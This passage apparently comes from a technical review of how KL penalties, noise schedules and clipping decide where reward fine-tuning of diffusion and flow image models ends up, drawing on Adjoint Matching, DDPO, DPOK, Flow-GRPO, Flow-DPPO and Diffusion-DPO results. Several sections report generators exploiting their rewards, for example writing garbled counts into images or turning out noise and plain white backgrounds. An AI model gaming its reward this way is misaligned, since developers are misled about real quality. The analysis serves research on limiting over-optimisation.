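Uehara and colleagues remove the bias by training the seed distribution as well. The best distribution weights each seed's original probability by Z(seed). In the two-seed case, Z is 1 for seed 1 and 4.19 for seed 2, so seed 2 should be drawn with probability 0.807. Seed 2 gives B with probability 0.881, so B's overall probability ends at 0.711, as intended.

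For a real model, this takes three stages. The method first generates images from the pretrained model and trains a network to predict how well a seed's images will score, then trains a second generator to produce seeds in the right proportions, and finally fine-tunes the original model on those seeds. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats the theory more rigorously and extends it to other divergences.

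A numerical shortcut in the first stage can move the endpoint again. When β is small, exp(r/β) becomes too large to estimate reliably, so Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting each seed's average reward instead. The shortcut is exact if rewards vary around the average in the same way for every seed. In the two-seed case they don't, because seed 1 always earns 0. The average rewards are 0 and 0.5, which gives seed 2 a probability of 0.731 and B a probability of 0.644.

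The new method did well in a test on short DNA sequences, where a learned reward stood in for a known measure of how strongly a protein binds to them. Fine-tuning without a KL penalty raised the learned reward to its maximum of 1.0, but true binding was only 0.76. PPO with a KL penalty scored 0.987 on the learned reward and 0.84 on true binding, and the new method scored 0.989 and 0.88. The advantage over PPO could have come from better optimization rather than from the seed training, because the new method used the gradient of the reward, which PPO does not, and no run removed the seed training alone.

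### The memoryless schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues leave the seeds alone and change the noise. They call a schedule *memoryless* if the seed and the final image are statistically independent in the reference model. For the mixture used here, their choice is

σ(t) = √( 2(1 − t)/t )

The noise is infinite at the start, falls to √2 halfway through, and vanishes at the end.

This schedule works because it makes the seed independent of the finished image. Run backwards, the generation path is plain noising, which shrinks the image and adds noise independent of it. A fraction t of the image remains at time t, so none remains in the seed at time 0. Every seed then has the same Z, and the bias disappears. With less noise, the reversed path has an extra term that depends on which images are likely, and this term leaves some information about the image in the seed.

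Other schedules can also be memoryless, but only if their noise grows without limit near the start. The schedule above has a further advantage: Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model fine-tuned with it produces the tilted policy under any sampling schedule, including one with no noise. At the optimum, the network is a correct denoiser for the tilted images, so the usual conversion between schedules remains valid. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that fine-tuning with a non-memoryless schedule ties the model to that schedule afterwards.

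The noise schedule used during fine-tuning affects where fine-tuning ends, even though it appears in the code as a sampler setting. After memoryless fine-tuning, the schedule used for sampling affects only the quality of the approximation. That choice still matters in practice because heavy noise requires many steps. With 10 steps, one fine-tuned model scored −2.10 on its training reward under memoryless sampling and 0.61 without noise. With 200 steps, it scored 0.87 under memoryless sampling and 0.77 without noise.

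For diffusion models, sampling with the memoryless schedule is equivalent to DDPM sampling in the limit of small steps. Developers who fine-tune with DDPM are therefore already using nearly the right schedule, but they lose this if they switch to DDIM without noise.

### The comparison of schedules

To train with this schedule, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues developed an algorithm also called Adjoint Matching. It generates images with memoryless noise, computes how the reward would change with each final image, and carries that gradient back along the path through the reference model. It then trains the network by regression to match the resulting corrections. The algorithm omits some terms of the exact gradient that average to zero at the optimum. Omitting them changes the route training takes, but training still has the same single fixed point.

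One set of runs fine-tuned a text-to-image flow model with the memoryless schedule, and another used a constant σ of 1. Both used β = 0.00008 and took their reward from ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences. Each fine-tuned model in the table generated its images with the schedule used to fine-tune it, and the model without fine-tuning used the memoryless schedule. HPS v2 is a preference model that was not used in training.

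| Fine-tuning schedule | ImageReward | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −1.384 | 16.2 | 53.6 |
| Constant, σ = 1 | 0.009 | 20.8 | 41.3 |
| Memoryless | 0.882 | 25.0 | 34.5 |

The constant schedule moved the model less, as the theory predicts. It also seems to have done more than raise the effective β, because a memoryless run with a β 12.5 times as large had about the same diversity, 40.9, but a reward of 0.550.

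The runs in this comparison had not converged, which weakens it as evidence about endpoints. The memoryless runs scored 0.299 after 250 iterations and 0.882 after 1,000, and a higher learning rate with adjusted momentum raised the score to 1.130. Two older algorithms that share Adjoint Matching's theoretical optimum scored −0.448 and −0.557 with the same β and schedule and similar training time. Those gaps are larger than the gap between the two schedules, so a difference in speed could account for much of the schedule gap. A one-dimensional example in the same paper is closer to a direct test of the endpoint. In that example, constant noise led to visibly wrong distributions, while the memoryless schedule reproduced the tilted distribution.

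### What deterministic sampling does to the penalty

For any nonzero change m, the divergence of a step, m²/(2s²), goes to infinity as the noise s goes to zero. Without noise, the exact path penalty is therefore infinite for any change to the path from a given seed. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that naive fine-tuning then has no effect, as in the σ = 0 row of the brightness table.

Code that fine-tunes with deterministic sampling must use a penalty other than the KL divergence. It could, for example, penalize the squared change in the network's predicted velocity without dividing by the noise. *WTF?!* (2026) shows that the path penalty becomes an *optimal transport* cost as the noise goes to zero. Such a cost depends on how far each image moves, whereas the KL divergence depends on how its probability changes.

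The two costs can lead to very different endpoints. Suppose the reference produces brightness 0 or 4, equally often, and the reward is again the brightness. With β = 1, the tilted policy produces 4 about 98 percent of the time and 0 otherwise. If the penalty is half the squared distance moved, every image gets brighter by 1, so the model produces 1 and 5 equally often, although the reference never produces either. This difference matters for reward hacking because a reward model is most likely to be wrong about images unlike those it was trained on.

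*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that a velocity penalty also penalizes changes to the path that don't change the distribution of images. The paper keeps this penalty for stability and adds another that acts directly on the generated images.

A deterministic generator can reach the tilted policy if only the distribution of its seeds changes and the network stays fixed. If each seed's probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward of the image that seed produces, the images follow the tilted policy. Uehara and colleagues say their full method does not suit purely deterministic models, but its seed-training stage contains this idea. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies it to generators that need only a few steps, with a KL penalty that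 keeps the learned noise close to the original noise.

### The schedule in code

No program can add infinite noise, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues add a small constant to the formula, equal to the length of one of their 40 time steps. The noise then starts at about 9. In the brightness example, fine-tuning with this finite schedule and exact sampling would still produce more than 99.9 percent of the intended shift for w = 1 and about 99 percent for w = 5. Near the end of the path, the theoretical noise almost vanishes and the network can hardly change. They add the same constant there because it made fine-tuning substantially faster.

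The cap on large errors may matter more. The code caps each regression error term because the early steps produce very large errors, and a capped term contributes no gradient. About three quarters of the terms from the first ten steps exceed the cap. A regression on noisy targets finds the right average only if it treats large and small errors alike, so dropping the large ones can move the fixed point. The paper doesn't measure this effect.

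*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) argues that the memoryless schedule may not be the best for training with a finite number of steps, because so much early noise can weaken the reward signal. It derives versions of the algorithm for general schedules and for deterministic control. These versions may train faster, but if the seeds stay fixed and still influence the image, a KL penalty on the path leads to the biased endpoint. *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (2025) avoids the control problem and approaches the tilted policy by repeatedly regressing on the rewards.

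*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) instead replaces the uniform penalty with one that varies over time, because image generators settle coarse features, such as outlines, before fine details. This amounts to using a different β at each stage of the path, so the weights also help determine where fine-tuning ends. In the two-seed case, keeping the seeds fixed is equivalent to an infinite β for the choice of seed. Compared with using β = 0.5 throughout, halving β for the choice of seed alone would raise B from 0.711 to 0.833.

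## What diffusion and flow fine-tuning runs report

In theory, β, the reference model and the noise schedule determine where an image model fine-tuned with a KL penalty ends up, while clipping and step size mostly affect how fast it gets there. Without a penalty, only the stopping point limits how far the model moves. The first large experiments on image generators used no penalty.

### Stopping by hand

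In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, by policy gradient, treating each denoising step as a decision. Their method, DDPO, had no KL penalty. The rewards were the size of the compressed image file, a predicted aesthetic score, and the match between the prompt and another model's description of the image. A run of 50,000 images took about 780 updates.

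At β = 0, the predicted endpoint is whatever output scores highest, and the runs moved toward it. When the reward favoured large files, the model eventually produced pure noise. When the prompt specified a number of animals, the model learned to write the number into the picture, for example "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Black and colleagues took their sample images from the last checkpoint before each model deteriorated. They justified this by citing Gao and colleagues' suggestion that a KL penalty may amount to early stopping.

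Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) added the penalty in *DPOK*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time, with ImageReward as the reward, for 20,000 images and about 10,000 gradient steps. They multiplied the reward by 10 and the divergence by 0.01, which amounts to β = 0.001. On the prompt "A green colored rabbit", the penalized model scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, while the model without a penalty sometimes drew oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. This comparison covers only one prompt, with 50 images per model.

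These runs were probably far from converged. Fan and colleagues also tried subtracting a learned estimate of the expected reward, which reduces noise without changing the average gradient. This should affect only the speed of training, but it raised ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51 on the prompt "A dog on the moon". Like a token-by-token penalty for text, their gradient omits each denoising step's effect on the divergence at later steps, so even a converged run would end somewhat away from the tilted policy.

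Black and colleagues compared the two methods on the same four prompts and got higher scores without a penalty after 20,000 images. But the comparison is mainly one of speed, because their learning rate was 30 times as high and the aesthetic score for one prompt had begun to fall by 25,000 images.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Flow-GRPO*, where they used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards. GenEval uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. The text reward measures how accurately the image shows requested words, and PickScore is a model of human preferences. The table gives the score on each task, along with DeQA, which rates freedom from distortion, and ImageReward, both measured on a separate set of prompts.

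| Run | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, β = 0 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, before training | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Text, β = 0 | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, before training | 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| PickScore, β = 0 | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
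| PickScore, β = 0.01 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The KL penalty slowed training, but the penalized runs eventually reached nearly the same task scores. This fits the theory, because Flow-GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, and under that normalization a coefficient of 0.04 is much too small to limit a success rate.

The difference in image quality is harder to explain. With a pass/fail reward, the optimum keeps the reference's mix of correct images even as β approaches zero, so it should keep their quality too. One explanation is that GenEval's detector favours simple, unambiguous pictures over other correct ones. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) points this out and reports a modest decline in PickScore late in its own GenEval runs. The other is that the model uses the same weights for every prompt. The reward does nothing to protect images for prompts outside the training set,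 whereas the penalty, although also computed only on training prompts, keeps the weights near values that worked for all prompts.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. In the exact theory, penalized and unpenalized runs that reach the same reward produce the same policy, so the table is evidence against exact equivalence. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two scores of 0.95, near the ceiling, can correspond to very different values of the effective β, and the runs aren't compared at equal divergence. Still, they are better evidence about endpoints than DPOK's runs because they continued until the task scores matched.

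When Liu and colleagues trained with PickScore as the reward and no KL penalty, image quality held up, but different seeds gave nearly the same picture in a single style. They show this collapse in sample images but don't measure diversity. Using the penalty prevented the collapse and reduced the gain of about 1.7 points by 0.1 points. The tilted policy concentrates in this way when rewards are continuous and β goes to zero.

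### Fewer sampling steps and more noise

To save time, Liu and colleagues generated training images in 10 denoising steps and test images in the usual 40. Training was more than four times as fast as with 40 steps on all three tasks and reached the same final reward. Going down to 5 steps brought no consistent further gain. They ran this comparison without a KL penalty, so it gives little evidence about whether the number of steps would change where a run with the penalty ends.

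Training with fewer sampling steps may also make the model worse later in the run. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) used 50 steps in training and 250 in testing, also with β = 0. After performance peaked, further training gradually reduced it. The paper attributes the decline to the model adapting to the training schedule, not to general overfitting. If that is right, the number of sampling steps used in training also affects where a run ends, unless the run stops before the decline.

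The noise level is a similar case. In the time convention of the last section, Flow-GRPO's noise is a · √((1 − t)/t), and a = √2 gives the memoryless schedule. Any positive a would make the image independent of the seed if the steps were infinitely small, but not with ten steps. A rough calculation for the brightness example uses w = 1 and ten equal steps, with the noise during the first step held at its value at the end of that step. A penalized run would then converge to 3 percent of the intended shift at a = 0.1, 79 percent at 0.7 and 96 percent at 1.

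In the text-rendering experiment, the reward rose slowly at a noise level of a = 0.1 and faster at a = 0.7, with no further improvement at a = 1. Much more noise ruined the images, and training failed with zero reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the slow progress at small a to too little exploration. The reward curve would also be lower if training at small a ended closer to the reference model, and only longer runs at small a could distinguish between these explanations.

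One code change seems to affect only the speed of fine-tuning. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) removed the division by the noise variance from the formula for a step's log-probability, because the variance is nearly zero at the end of the path. The change sped up early training in Flow-GRPO, and final performance was comparable.

### Clipping on image models

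*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that for flow models, too, the clipping range has no effect when every update uses fresh samples. Most recipes reuse samples, and the probability ratio that clipping limits then varies from sample to sample even when the policy has moved equally far. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logarithm of this ratio has an average of −D and a standard deviation of √(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the old and new policies at one denoising step. At D = 0.5 and limits of 0.8 and 1.2, about 61 percent of samples fall below the lower limit and 25 percent above the upper one.

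*GRPO-Guard* (2025) had observed this downward shift in training and gave it as the reason clipping failed to restrain over-optimization in some runs. It rescales the ratios to correct the shift. Ping and colleagues instead extend DPPO to image models, where they can compute D exactly at each step.

They compared these methods on several models. The table shows results at the end of training for FLUX.2 klein, a model with 9 billion parameters, with GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, as the only reward. The next two columns are preference scores on unrelated prompts, and the last is the reported divergence from the original model.

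| Method | GenEval2 | PickScore | HPS v2 | Divergence (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 | 0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 | 0.77 |
| GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 | 1.07 |
| Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 | 0.17 |

The three methods earned similar rewards but produced quite different models. A limit on distance from the sampler should affect only the path, so these results go against a simple division between settings that decide the endpoint and those that only set speed, but they do not show that the endpoints differ. Under every method, scores on unrelated prompts rose and later fell, so the policies were still moving, and GRPO-Guard may just have been further past its peak.

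On Stable Diffusion 3.5, training with a divergence limit of 10⁻⁷ was slower at first but ended slightly higher than training with a limit of 10⁻⁵, which was less stable. When each batch was used for two rounds of updates, methods with ratio clipping levelled off or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving.

### Varying β in online training

Ping and colleagues also tried three strengths of the reference penalty on FLUX.2 klein, with GenEval2 and three preference scores as joint rewards. A coefficient of 0.001 gave a higher final GenEval2 score than no penalty, without lowering the other rewards. This could not happen at convergence, because any penalty lowers the best attainable combined reward, so the penalty must have improved the course of training. Ping and colleagues say it suppressed early exploitation of the preference scores, which left the reward gradients better balanced.

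*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a wider range of the KL coefficient β, from 0.0001 to 0.01, in DiffusionNFT, a method that trains on noised versions of the model's own images instead of its sampling paths. With joint rewards, the smallest β gave the highest reward, as theory predicts. Stronger penalties brought only scattered gains in quality, and other measures often got worse. The paper concludes that limiting the size of the drift does not preserve what matters for quality, which it links to the structure behind classifier-free guidance, where the sampler exaggerates the difference between predictions made with and without the prompt. But a very large β would have to restore the original model and its quality, so the values tested may have been too small for the penalty to have much effect.

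*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) had more success with the same base method. Its adaptive KL penalty kept rewards high and reduced plain white backgrounds, a typical exploit.

*GARDO* (2025) argues that a penalty for leaving a mediocre reference impedes learning. In the exact theory, a penalized run does earn less reward after any given number of updates, but this is because its endpoint is closer to the reference. *GARDO* uses a measure of uncertainty to set how much of the penalty applies. This amounts to a β that differs between images, so it should change the endpoint as well as the speed.

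All this tuning takes a lot of compute. *DeRaDiff* (2026) calls a sweep over β the standard way to choose the strength of alignment, and replaces it by blending the reference and one fine-tuned model during sampling. The blend is exact for complete distributions. If the trained model π_β is the tilted policy at β, then π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ, rescaled, is the tilted policy at β/λ. For example, an equal blend of the reference and the model for β = 0.5 gives the model for β = 1. Diffusion models have to be blended step by step, so the result is approximate. If training stopped early, the blend also starts from a different β than the one set for training.

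All of these experiments used still images. Liu and colleagues leave video to future work and expect it to need far more computation, which would make training to convergence even harder.

### Why Diffusion-DPO has a β in the thousands

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models in 2023. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, usually uses a β of several thousand. A β of 0.1 is common for language models, but the two values are on different scales.

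Like the KL penalty, Diffusion-DPO works with whole denoising paths instead of finished images, so it needs the log-ratio of a path. Each step is a bell curve, so its log-ratio is a difference between two squared distances. Averaged over noised versions of the image, it becomes a weight w times G(y), the reference's squared error in predicting the noise minus the trained model's. There are T steps, and training picks one at random and multiplies by T. The loss is then

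−log σ( β · T · w · [ G(preferred) − G(rejected) ] )

Sampling one random step at a time moves an average outside the logarithm, so the resulting loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss for paths.

The formula sums the squared error over all the numbers that encode an image. Training code commonly uses the mean squared error instead and absorbs T and w into β. Suppose T = 1,000, w = 0.005 and an image has 16,384 numbers. A reported β of 2,000 then corresponds to a β in the formula of 2,000/(1,000 · 0.005 · 16,384), or about 0.024. The conversion depends on the resolution, the noise schedule and the weighting.

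Reported values of β are not comparable, even for the same base model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, *SIPO* (2025) found that Diffusion-DPO did best at a β of about 1, while *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) used 2,000 in one of its tests of a related loss.

Both papers report that performance rises and then falls as β grows. *SIPO* measured this after a fixed amount of training, so its curve depends on both how fast each run moved and where it would have ended. At very small β, the model fell far below its starting quality. Under plain gradient descent, a small β should have kept a short run close to the reference, so the optimizer probably rescaled the gradients, as Adam does. Performance also dropped after 4,000 steps. A late decline like this is expected when each pair has only one label, because the loss then has no finite optimum.

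*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) updates the reference during training, which should move the endpoint. It also varies the reward scale across denoising steps. This lowered the divergence from the original model and still raised the score, so a run's distance from its starting point does not determine its quality.

### Adding a loss on real data

Another way to keep a model close to its starting point is to continue training it on real examples. *MedicalDPO* (2026) fine-tunes a model that converts CT scans into PET images. With the preference loss alone, all four accuracy measures after 20 epochs improved as β rose from 50 to 800, but even at 800 they were worse than before fine-tuning. A larger β would at best have undone the fine-tuning. The final method keeps β at 100 and adds the original training loss, weighted by λ.

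The original loss approximately measures KL(data ‖ π), which reverses the order of the distributions in the usual penalty and replaces the reference with real images. Its weight and the choice of data therefore both affect where fine-tuning ends. If the data contain better images than the reference produces, this loss can improve the model beyond its starting quality, which a KL penalty to the reference cannot do.

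In 2023, Fan and colleagues tested a related method, which trained the model to imitate images from the pretrained model, each weighted by its reward plus a constant γ. The optimum is proportional to π_ref · (r + γ). In the two-response example, B would end at 0.733 for γ = 0.1 and at 0.231 for γ = 5. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the tilted policy, but here adding 5 moves the endpoint almost all the way back to the reference. In their experiments with γ from 0.1 to 5, this method raised the aesthetic score slightly at best and tended to lower ImageReward.
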